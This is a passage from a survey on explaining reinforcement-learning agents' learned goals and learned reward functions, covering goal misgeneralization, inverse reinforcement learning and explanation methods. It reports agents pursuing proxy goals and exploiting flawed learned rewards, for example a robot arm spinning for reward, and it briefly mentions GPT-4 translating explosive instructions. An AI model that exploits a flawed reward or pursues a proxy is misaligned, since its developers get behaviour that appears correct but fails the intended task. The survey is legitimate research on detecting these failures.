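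No published study appears to have shown people reward-based explanations of an agent with a known proxy goal. Such a study could use the two drQ agents suggested in the previous section for the game with apples, monsters and shields. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would have to run many episodes to confirm that the agents behave alike until the monsters are gone and that only one keeps collecting shields afterward.

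Each participant would see one agent, only in scenes with monsters. Some would see videos alone, and others would see the same videos with reward bars. All would first describe the agent's goal in their own words, because a list of options could suggest the answer. They would then predict what the agent does when no monsters are left, and rate their confidence. A prediction would be correct if it matched what that agent actually does.

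The researchers would have to report the results for each agent separately. Suppose 60% of people who see only videos predict that their agent will stop collecting shields, and that adding bars for apples and monsters raises this to 85% for both agents:

| Agent | What it does without monsters | Correct with videos only | Correct with videos and bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward | Stops collecting shields | 60% | 85% |
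| Pursues the proxy | Keeps collecting shields | 40% | 15% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% |

In these invented results, the bars help people predict the first agent but mislead them about the second, so on average they appear to make no difference. A study that included only the first agent, as most studies of reward bars in effect do, would report an improvement of 25 percentage points.

If the bars did not change people's predictions for the second agent, they would be uninformative about the proxy but not misleading. Another group, including some developers, could see bars from scenes without monsters. This would test whether people notice a misplaced monster bar, as eight people noticed the odd penalties in the strategy game.

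Researchers could also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone correct the agent. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names a feature whose effect on its learned reward is uncertain, such as the position of a person or a laptop, and asks for demonstrations. The researchers train a new reward function on these demonstrations and score the movements it selects on the true reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar measure but has people choose between pairs of movements. The true reward is an appropriate standard here because the researchers want to know whether people can bring the robot closer to the intended objective.

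Rachum and colleagues plan to compare explanation methods, including reward decomposition, by how much they help to repair broken agents. A language model that can write and run code would take the place of a human developer. It would try to fix an agent with the help of one method, and its score would be the share of the lost performance that it recovers:

score = (repaired − broken) / (sound − broken)

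If a broken agent earns 2, a sound one earns 10 and the repaired one earns 8, the repair has recovered 6 of the 8 lost points, for a score of 0.75. The same model would also attempt the repair without an explanation, to show how much the method adds. The proposal, dated August 2026, contains no results.

Rachum and colleagues describe several of the planned faults as goal misgeneralization, but most of them don't fit the definition used here. Some misspecify the reward, for example by adding a penalty that makes an agent hover near small treasures. Another fault makes a temperature sensor read five degrees too high. An agent trained to cool a data centre in summer and then used in winter might pursue a proxy, but it might also lose its skill.

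The researchers predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a symptom that is real but did not cause the fault. For an agent that runs to the end of the level, a chart bar showing predicted coin reward could have this effect, because the agent does predict that reward. Adding such an agent to the benchmark would test this. But a language model may not read a chart as people do, so the researchers would still need to repeat the test with human developers.

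## Inferring the learned objective from behaviour

To check an explanation that names an agent's goal, researchers need an account of the goal that does not come from the designer's reward, and they can look for one in the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would account for observed actions. Engineers use it mainly to learn what people want, for instance by watching them drive, but the same mathematics applies to a trained agent. The result is a behavioural objective, so it does not describe what happens inside the network.

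### From actions to a reward function

A popular version is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that an agent favours trajectories with more reward but does not always take the best one:

p(τ | R) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, and the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ the agent could have taken. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

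Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate reward after someone has watched the agent:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to R beforehand.

An agent starts on cell 1 of the corridor with cells 0 to 4. For simplicity, it can only walk straight to cell 4 or cell 0. An observer considers three candidate rewards, each giving 2 for reaching its target. If walking right reaches the target and walking left does not, the agent goes right with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88.

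| Candidate target | Chance of going right, coin on cell 4 | Chance of going right, coin on cell 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The right-hand end | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The left-hand end | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The observer starts with a prior of one third for each candidate objective and sees the agent walk right with the coin on cell 4. The probabilities become 47% for the coin, 47% for the right-hand end and 6% for the left-hand end. After ten such walks the left-hand end is practically ruled out, but the other two are at 50% each, and more walks of the same kind won't separate them. If the coin then moves to cell 0 and the agent still goes right, the probability of the right-hand end rises to 88%. After three walks of this kind, the right-hand end is about 400 times as likely as the coin.

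Nobody can list every candidate reward for a video game, so practical methods search for one that fits well. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, write the quantity to maximize as:

J(R) = U_R(E) − max [ U_R(π) + H(π) ]

U_R(E) is the average reward that the observed trajectories E would earn under R. The maximum runs over all policies π, and H(π) measures how random a policy is. A program guesses a reward and trains a policy on it. It then raises the reward for whatever the observed agent does more often than the policy, retrains the policy, and repeats these adjustments until the policy behaves like the agent.

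### Telling a wrong goal from a malfunction

This procedure always returns a reward function, even for an agent that has broken down. Langosco and colleagues therefore define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a trajectory, that a goal-directed agent produced it or that a "device" following a fixed rule did. They tested the comparison in a 20-by-20 grid.

Their candidate agents each had the goal of reaching one square. An agent took the best step towards its square with probability 1 − ε and a random step otherwise, and the researchers averaged over all values of ε. This rule replaces the exponential formula above, but the logic is the same. Their devices chose each move based on what was directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square.

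The researchers did not train a network for this test. They wrote scripts that produced four kinds of trajectory:

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
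| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more likely trajectory. If both explanations start out equally probable, the last column is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). The misgeneralizing trajectory is millions of times likelier under the agent explanation, because a single target accounts for all its steps. The wandering one is about 20 times likelier as the product of a device. (The published logarithms are rounded, so they give 0.05 for that row and not exactly 0.0674.)

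The method thus distinguishes skilled pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence, at least in clear-cut cases. To identify which goal the agent pursues, the observer also needs the posterior over candidate squares. In the first row, "the usual place" and "wherever the goal is" are the same square, so the observer could not distinguish them by any calculation.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculations become intractable in large environments. The grid avoided both problems because the possible goals were a short list of squares. In CoinRun, an observer would have to think of listing the wall at the end of the level as a candidate before the method could give it any probability. Because the probabilities of the listed candidates always add up to 1, one of them can look convincing even if the true objective is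 missing from the list.

### Why training runs are not enough

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity in inferred rewards. Representational ambiguity comes from the way we write rewards down. Suppose four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent with these rewards would behave the same as one with the original rewards in every environment. We can't distinguish the two versions by experiment, but for most purposes we don't need to, because they differ only in their units. Amin and Singh also class the constant reward as a representational ambiguity. It makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

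Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the situations the observer has seen. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Either x is the only rewarding square, or the agent may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, which it passes through whenever a shortest path to x goes through it. The agent's behaviour in a second maze, with different walls, shows that y matters to it. In a third, the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the discount factor were 0.8, this would mean that the reward at y is more than 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of the reward at x.

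The same ambiguity arises in the corridor when the coin lies on cell 4, and in CoinRun's training levels. Langosco and colleagues note that such ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization. An observer who watches only training runs therefore can't tell the possible objectives apart any better than the training process could.

Observing the agent in situations where the candidates would lead to different behaviour resolves this ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over what each action leads to can recover the reward of every state to any desired precision. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. To value a third state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent prefers the state to a 50/50 gamble, its reward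 is above the midpoint of the two extremes. The experimenter then raises the probability of the best state to 75%, and so on, halving the uncertainty each time. Because one environment can contain many such choices, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

Real experimenters have less freedom. In a simulation, Amin and Singh limited themselves to building walls in a grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. For several mazes, they propose choosing each new one to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and they prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from 2017,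 also uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity, and observes that most earlier methods were designed only to mimic behaviour in the environments they were given.

These proofs assume that the agent acts optimally for one fixed reward in every environment, which a trained network may not do. For example, neither a reward for cheese nor a reward for the corner fits the simulated mice that reached the cheese in most positions but not all. An experimenter who combined several mazes could find that no reasonable reward fits the agent's behaviour in all of them, which would at least show that a one-goal explanation is wrong.

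### When the observer misjudges how the agent chooses

Suppose the corridor agent aims for the coin, but a fault makes it step right whenever it tries to step left. With the coin on cell 0, it walks right three times. The calculation above then favours the right-hand end by about 400 to 1. Watching for longer makes the wrong answer more certain, because maximum-entropy IRL treats mistakes as random and this agent makes the same mistake every time.

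Zhou and Li, citing Skalse and Abate, write that false assumptions about how preferences relate to behaviour are, along with ambiguity, a crucial cause of wrongly inferred rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's reward and its way of choosing, so inferring the two together from behaviour does not solve the problem on its own.

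An agent can be described by a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees the policy π and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Whatever the policy, every reward belongs to such a pair, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output π. An agent that always walks right could want to reach the right-hand end and choose its actions well. It could equally hate the right-hand end and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and walk right regardless. Observing the agent in other environments does not help, because each pair can account for its behaviour in all of them.

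Scientists usually deal with this underdetermination by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and find that this does not favour the sensible answer. Any pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy π. A pair with no reward and a planner that outputs π contains hardly anything else, so it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so an agent's supposed goal and its opposite are about equally simple. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to specify every bias and its strength.

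To choose between the pairs, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or reasonable conduct, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They suggest that people share these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants.

The paper acknowledges limits to this result. Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any pair the shortest. The claim that the realistic pair is longer is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The paper also suggests that one could assume more than nothing without assuming that all errors are random, and cites an early attempt that starts by assuming random errors and then adapts its planner to the data.

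The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy and so can predict every action without naming a goal. All the compatible pairs make the same predictions, so a developer who only wants to know whether the trained agent will stop for the coin can use any of them. The choice matters once someone acts on the reward itself, for example by training a new agent on it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an unlucky choice could then lose at least half as much reward as the worst possible policy would.

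Developers also have evidence beyond behaviour. They know which reward the agent was trained on, can retrain it with small changes and can look inside its network. For the faulty corridor agent, they could compare the action the network selects with the step the agent takes. They still make assumptions when they interpret this evidence, but they can check many of them.

### Keeping several hypotheses open

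When the data fit two rewards about equally well, reporting only the best-fitting one hides the uncertainty. A policy trained on the best-fitting reward can also fail the task. Zhou and Li describe a small task in which an agent must reach each of two places with a probability of at least one half. Maximum-entropy IRL infers a reward for the first place alone, and a policy trained on that reward reaches the second less than a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li keep every reward that fits the demonstrations well enough and train a policy to minimize its largest regret over that set, which succeeds at the task when the set is large enough.

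In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to the game in which the coin agent ran to the end of the level. Their program learned to tell rewarded from unrewarded moments on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then collected images from 50 levels where the coin lay elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and produced two reward functions that both fit the training data. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

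The researchers used these hypotheses in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two rewards. For another agent, the program could show a person two images, one that scored highly under each hypothesis, and the person would pick the image that showed success. The researchers then trained this agent on the chosen reward. They tested all their agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

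| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Cycles at random through moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Averages the two hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Uses the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just by moving right. Standard training added less than 4 percentage points, perhaps only because the agent got better at dodging hazards. Training with the chosen hypothesis added about 16, and that agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, so it was evidently trying to get the coin. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to find out when it produces useful hypotheses.

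Armstrong and colleagues wanted to recover the intended objective, not to explain what an existing agent had learned, but their pair of images would make a good explanation. A user told that an agent "is going to the coin or to the right-hand end, and its behaviour so far fits both" would know what remains uncertain and which level to try next. The figures of 47% and 47% in the corridor show the same uncertainty. However, the program needed images from levels where the coin had moved, so someone still had to supply situations that distinguish the two objectives.

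### Testing what an agent intends

A learned objective can be stated as a reward function, but people more often explain an action by what someone meant to achieve with it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) formally defines this kind of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, so that it would lose this reason if the outcome were going to happen anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, since making it certain would not stop him from wanting to start the fire.

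For an agent with utility U that follows policy π, the central condition is that some alternative policy π′ satisfies:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π]

Suppose the coin lies on cell 4 of the corridor and walking there from cell 1 is worth 8.1. Now suppose the agent instead stands still, and someone delivers the coin at the moment the agent would have reached it. If the agent values the coin, standing still is also worth 8.1, so the condition holds. If it values only the right-hand end, standing still is worth nothing, so getting the coin was not its reason for walking. An agent may have several reasons that are sufficient only together, so the full definition allows a set of outcomes. The set must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects.

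An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utility. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the policy changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy for its circumstances and changes its policy only when it gains from the change.

They apply the behavioural test to the two kinds of CoinRun agent. When experimenters put the coin in front of the agent trained with coins only at the end, it still runs to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its run. In the same test, an agent trained with coins in many places takes the coin and no longer heads for the end, so it did intend to get the coin. These results agree with the other evidence about these agents and give an explanation that a non-expert could understand.

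Placing a coin in front of the agent only approximates guaranteeing it the coin, because the agent still has to take it. In Langosco's training environment, touching the coin also ended the level, so a tester would have to change that rule to see what an agent does once it has the coin. Ward and colleagues say that checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

The assumption that the agent adapts is a more serious problem. After training, a network responds only to what it observes. If a tester guarantees the coin without showing this on the screen, even an agent that tracks the coin will keep walking towards it, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the agent did not intend to get the coin. The opposite error can also occur. Ward and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that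 they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have changed what the model recognized, or how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

### Intentions in a graph of behaviour

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, estimate intentions from recordings alone, without access to the agent's reward or network. Their method has four steps:

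1. Describe each recorded state by a few statements that a person can understand, such as "the agent is holding soup".
2. Count how often each action and each next state follow from every state. The result is a policy graph.
3. Propose desires. A desire is an action in a certain kind of state, such as using the serving counter while holding soup.
4. For every state, calculate the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil each desire.

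This last probability is the intention I_d(s). It is the sum of the probabilities of all paths from state s that end with the desired action. Suppose an agent holding soup at the serving counter delivers it with probability 0.9. From across the kitchen, the agent reaches the counter with the soup with probability 0.9 and otherwise never delivers it, so its intention there is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Before picking up the soup, the agent has a 0.6 probability of reaching that state across the kitchen, so its intention is 0.6 × 0.81 ≈ 0.49.

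The user also sets a commitment threshold. At 0.5, the method attributes an intention to deliver soup in the first two of these states but not in the third. Two measures describe the quality of the explanations. Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in states with an attributed intention. Reliability is the average probability, over that time, that the agent will fulfil the intention. If the agent spends 5% of its time at the counter and 10% across the kitchen with soup, interpretability is 15% and reliability is (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.81) / 0.15 = 84%. Lowering the threshold lets the method explain more of the behaviour, but the explanations are wrong more often.

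The researchers tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup together. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute an intention to one agent 77% of the time (its interpretability), and the agent fulfilled these intentions with a probability of 91% (its reliability). In another kitchen, they could attribute an intention to agents that specialized in delivering soup only about 15% of the time. An agent that moved at random also scored high on reliability, because in a few rare states random moves usually complete a task. A high reliability score is therefore not very informative when interpretability is low.

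Neither measure shows that the graph is a good model of the agent. For one agent, the researchers built four graphs from increasingly detailed descriptions of the states and let each graph play in the agent's place. The two simplest graphs scored nothing, compared with about 108 for the agent, while the two most detailed did at least as well as the agent. Yet the intention measures were similar for all four.

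The user must also supply the desires, and is likely to start with the ones the designer had in mind. If someone builds a graph from training runs of the corridor agent that always heads right, and proposes the desire "reach the coin", the intention is 1 in every state and both measures are perfect. In a graph built from runs with the coin on cell 0, the same desire scores 0, while "reach the right-hand end" still scores 1. The measures can expose a proxy goal, but only if the recordings include situations where it differs from the intended goal and someone thinks to propose it as a desire.

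Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues offer some help with the second requirement. They plot the agent's intentions over time and look for stretches where it has none or fails to fulfil one. In one recording, an agent holding soup next to the serving counter did not deliver it but kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter it shared with its partner. The researchers suspect it had learned that clearing onions off this counter leads to reward, since the partner needed the space to pass it plates. That would be a proxy goal that nobody had listed among the desires. They did not test this, but someone could give the agent soup and a free path to the serving counter, then compare what it does with and without an onion on the shared counter.

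## Explaining and testing a learned reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning usually produces another neural network, and nobody can tell what it rewards by reading its weights. The same is true of reward functions learned from people's rankings, which engineers use when the intended objective is too hard to write down. The engineers then train an agent on the learned function's output instead of a specified reward, so if the function rewards the wrong thing, the agent may well learn the wrong thing too. Some researchers have therefore tried to explain the reward function itself, ideally before anyone deploys an agent trained on it.

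### Accurate on test data, wrong in use

To learn from rankings, a program collects pairs of trajectories, A and B, and a judgement of which is better. It then adjusts a network r until this formula fits the judgements:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If r scores B two points above A, for example, the judge should prefer B about 88% of the time. The obvious check is whether the network predicts judgements it was not trained on.

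This check can be misleading, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward networks for three simulated robots on about 52,000 comparisons each, with judgements generated from a known true reward. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, the network got 96.6% of new comparisons right. But an agent trained on this network succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an agent trained on the true reward. It folded its arm and spun, because fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the data.

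The reward network for a feeding robot rewarded a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a low absolute distance. The two are the same as long as the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in most of the data. But the robot could get even more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head, where the signed distance is negative.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. In practice, a reward network with low error can still produce a policy with high regret, mainly because training leads the policy into situations the data did not cover. A learned reward function can also produce good behaviour in one agent but fail when researchers reuse it to train a new agent from scratch. McKinney, Duan and colleagues study such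 failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

### Saliency maps and handmade inputs

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, believed they were the first to apply tools for interpreting neural networks to reward functions. They trained networks to reproduce the known rewards of simple games, which should be easier than learning from people's noisy judgements. They then used two kinds of saliency map. One shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the predicted reward, and the other shows how much blurring each region of the image would change it. The researchers used the maps to form hypotheses about what a network was doing, then tested these with images they made by hand.

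In one game, an agent on a grid earns 1 for covering a goal block, which lies in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network receives an image from before each step and one from after it. The game's own code finds the goal in the earlier image and checks whether the agent covers it in the later one. The saliency map showed that the network responded mainly to the later image, so the researchers guessed that it had learned to pay 1 whenever no goal block was visible. In normal play, this rule is always right, because the block disappears only when the agent covers it. The handmade images confirmed the guess:

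| Handmade input | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | A large negative number |

The agents' behaviour had not revealed this flaw. Agents trained on the network's output earned almost as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward, even when the grid had two goals. On that grid, the network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for anything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the flaw would be disastrous if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks. An agent trained there would go to that object and earn no true reward.

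They also examined networks for two Atari games. The predicted reward depended mostly on the ball's position in Breakout, as it should, but mostly on the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest updates the score at the moment of the reward, so the network could predict reward just by detecting a change in the score pixels. Breakout updates the score one step later, which rules out this shortcut.

Agents trained on the Breakout network earned 39% as much as agents trained on the true reward, and those trained on the Seaquest network earned 41% as much. Here, too, a developer looking only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect that the Breakout network relied on the ball and the Seaquest network on the scoreboard.

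The maps can also raise false alarms. When the researchers removed the score from Seaquest, the network's output became much noisier, but an agent trained on that output still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. A saliency map doesn't distinguish changes in output that affect the best policy from changes that don't. Changing the units of the reward leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods can also miss problems, giving developers a false sense of security.

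### Comparing two stretches of behaviour

Saliency maps show which inputs affect a reward function's output, but not which behaviour it encourages. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) addresses this by showing a short stretch of an agent's behaviour beside an alternative that starts in the same state, with the average reward per step for each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves gets 2. A user would need another pair to tell whether the function penalizes swerving or getting close to the other lane.

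There are far too many alternatives to show, so a program selects them by six criteria:

| Criterion | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward between the two stretches |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change in reward that earlier explanations did not cover |
| State importance | A starting state where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others |
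| Realisticness | An alternative with a higher reward than the original, since an agent trained on this reward would be more likely to produce it |
| Sparsity | Short stretches |

The program scales each criterion to between 0 and 1 and computes a weighted sum. Some criteria conflict. For instance, an alternative with a very different reward tends to be longer and less like the original. In the most informative set of weights the researchers found, validity and proximity each had a weight of 0.98. If one alternative scores 0.9 for validity and 0.4 for proximity, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9, these criteria contribute 1.27 to the first total and 1.37 to the second. The program therefore ranks the more similar alternative higher if their other scores are equal.

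The search for alternatives adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games:

1. Start from a state in the agent's original trajectory.
2. Pick a promising partial alternative and extend it by one action. Stopping is always an option.
3. Complete the alternative with random actions and calculate the quality of the resulting pair.
4. Use this result to update the estimated quality of the actions that led there.
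5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, take the best action and search again from the new state, until the alternative ends.
6. Do this for every state in the original trajectory and keep the best pair.

A simpler method departs from the original trajectory three times and then follows the agent's policy. The researchers also generated alternatives at random as a baseline.

They tested the explanations in a simulated burning building, where the true reward was 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. They collected 1,000 demonstrations from an agent trained on this reward and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from them. Since the demonstrator was a trained agent, we can also treat the inferred function as an estimate of that agent's behavioural objective.

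The researchers used a neural network in place of a person reading the explanations. They trained it on 800 pairs, described by 46 features such as the number of people saved and the distance to the extinguisher. For each pair, the network predicted the reward of each stretch and the difference between the two. The researchers then measured how well its predictions for new pairs correlated with the function's actual rewards.

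The tree search produced the most informative explanations, but the correlations were no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. The simpler method did significantly worse, and random alternatives did much worse still. When a linear model replaced the neural network, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 and the simpler method did best. The best kind of explanation therefore depends on the learner, and Wehner and colleagues did not test any people.

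Their standard is better than the one in many user studies, because the stand-in could score well only by predicting what the function rewards, not by guessing what the designer wanted. But they did not test whether the explanations helped anyone find a fault. The search also ignores actions that the current agent would almost never take, so it could miss strange behaviour that a newly trained agent might discover, such as spinning an arm. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a related method for language models, editing an answer to remove a suspected reason for its score.

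### Correcting a reward through its explanation

An explanation is more useful if the person who spots a fault can also correct it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which dogs always appear with a person. In a simplified version, the reward for failing to stop is w₁ × person + w₂ × dog, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. Weights of −10 and 0 give the same reward for a person with a dog as weights of −5 and −5. The recordings can't distinguish between these two functions, but a list of the weights shows that the first has no penalty for failing to stop for a dog without a person.

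The method works as follows:

1. A program calculates how probable each candidate reward function is, given a set of ranked trajectories, and selects the most probable.
2. A tester chooses states from the recordings. For each one, the program reports the reward and how much each feature influences it.
3. The tester accepts or rejects each explanation.
4. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct influences or compares the explanation with one from another candidate and picks the better of the two.
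5. The program rules out every candidate that conflicts with this feedback, selects the most probable of the rest and returns to step 2. It stops when the explanations pass every test.

If the reward function is a neural network, the program instead retrains it to fit both the rankings and the feedback.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the correct influences are the weights, so a tester who can supply them needs to do so only once. A tester who instead chooses between two explanations gives less information. Mahmud and colleagues show that if the explanations are random, each choice halves the set of candidates on average, so ruling out x% of them takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) choices. Seven are enough to rule out 99%. Real explanations may not be random.

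Tests of the method used five small simulated domains, where the training data always left something ambiguous. The table shows the average true reward in new conditions when the tester chose between explanations. Gradients show the size and direction of each feature's influence, while the saliency maps here show only its size.

| Domain | Ambiguity in the training data | Rankings alone | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
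|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs always appear with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | There is no lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Road navigation | Roads with good phone reception have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Coins and enemies have fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

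Adding more rankings of the same kind stopped improving accuracy in new conditions after 128 trajectories for the weighted sums and 1,024 for the neural networks, so extra rankings were no substitute for this feedback.

In DogWalk, saliency maps showed that dogs mattered but not whether their influence was positive or negative. Feedback on the maps led to a much worse reward than no feedback.

The method's advantage is that nobody has to stage the situation that would reveal the fault, such as a dog alone in the road. But the tester must know which features ought to matter, and the features must have names. The paper reports no human participants, and its theory assumes that the tester never makes a mistake.

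Some evidence suggests that people can use such explanations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Their new demonstrations improved the robot's learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale when it named the feature it was unsure about, but worsened the reward by 0.016 when they had only watched its current behaviour. However, the robot always named the right feature, and the learning program weighted the new demonstrations accordingly.

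### From the reward function to the policy

Michaud and colleagues argue that a reward function may be easier to understand than a policy trained on it. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor can't predict which turns a local friend will take on the way to the airport but can predict that the friend will arrive there. The visitor can predict this because the friend is trying to reach the airport.

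A learned reward function, however, is still only a training signal, and a policy trained on it can learn another goal. Suppose a program learns a reward from rankings of walks in the five-cell corridor, and an agent then trains on that reward, always with the coin on cell 4. Someone then moves the coin to cell 0:

| Reward function pays for | Agent has learned to pursue | A correct explanation of the reward names | What the agent does |
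|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | The coin | The coin | Goes to the coin |
| The coin | The right-hand end | The coin | Walks away from the coin |
| The right-hand end | The right-hand end | The right-hand end | Walks away from the coin |
| The right-hand end | The coin | The right-hand end | Goes to the coin |

If the reward function rewards reaching the coin but the agent pursues the right-hand end of the level, a tester would accept every explanation of the reward and the agent would still fail. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this kind of failure as a fundamental limitation of training on human judgements.

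CoinRush resembles CoinRun but tests for a different error. Langosco's CoinRun agent learned a proxy even though its reward was right, whereas in CoinRush the reward function could be wrong. Mahmud and colleagues computed a policy from that function to solve the new levels, and Michaud and colleagues likewise trained agents in each changed game. Neither group's experiment could therefore reveal a proxy that an agent had learned in earlier training.

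Of the three methods, only the one by Wehner and colleagues uses a policy to build its explanations. The policy supplies the original behaviour, determines which states count as important and limits which alternatives the search considers, but the explanation is still about the reward function. If many alternatives earned much more reward than the agent's behaviour, that could hint at a problem with the policy. However, the comparison covers only a short stretch of behaviour and leaves out later rewards, so an agent could have a good reason to accept less reward for a few steps.

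Tien and colleagues check more directly whether the reward function or the policy is at fault. They compare the learned reward earned by the badly behaved agent with that earned by an agent trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the learned reward was 45.0 for the agent that spun its arm and only 3.4 for the one that reached for the target. The spinning agent was therefore doing well by the reward it trained on, and the fault lay in the reward function.

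The opposite result would be that the learned reward in the corridor is higher for walking left to the coin, but the agent walks right anyway. Correcting the explanation of the reward function would not then explain why the agent walks right, so the developer would have to examine the agent's policy.

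## Explanations built from what the agent expects and represents

A developer who finds nothing wrong with the reward function needs to explain the policy in terms other than reward. Some researchers record which states an agent expects to reach. Others build agents that choose actions based on concepts people have named, or look for goals and plans in a trained network's activity.

### Two futures with the same Q-value

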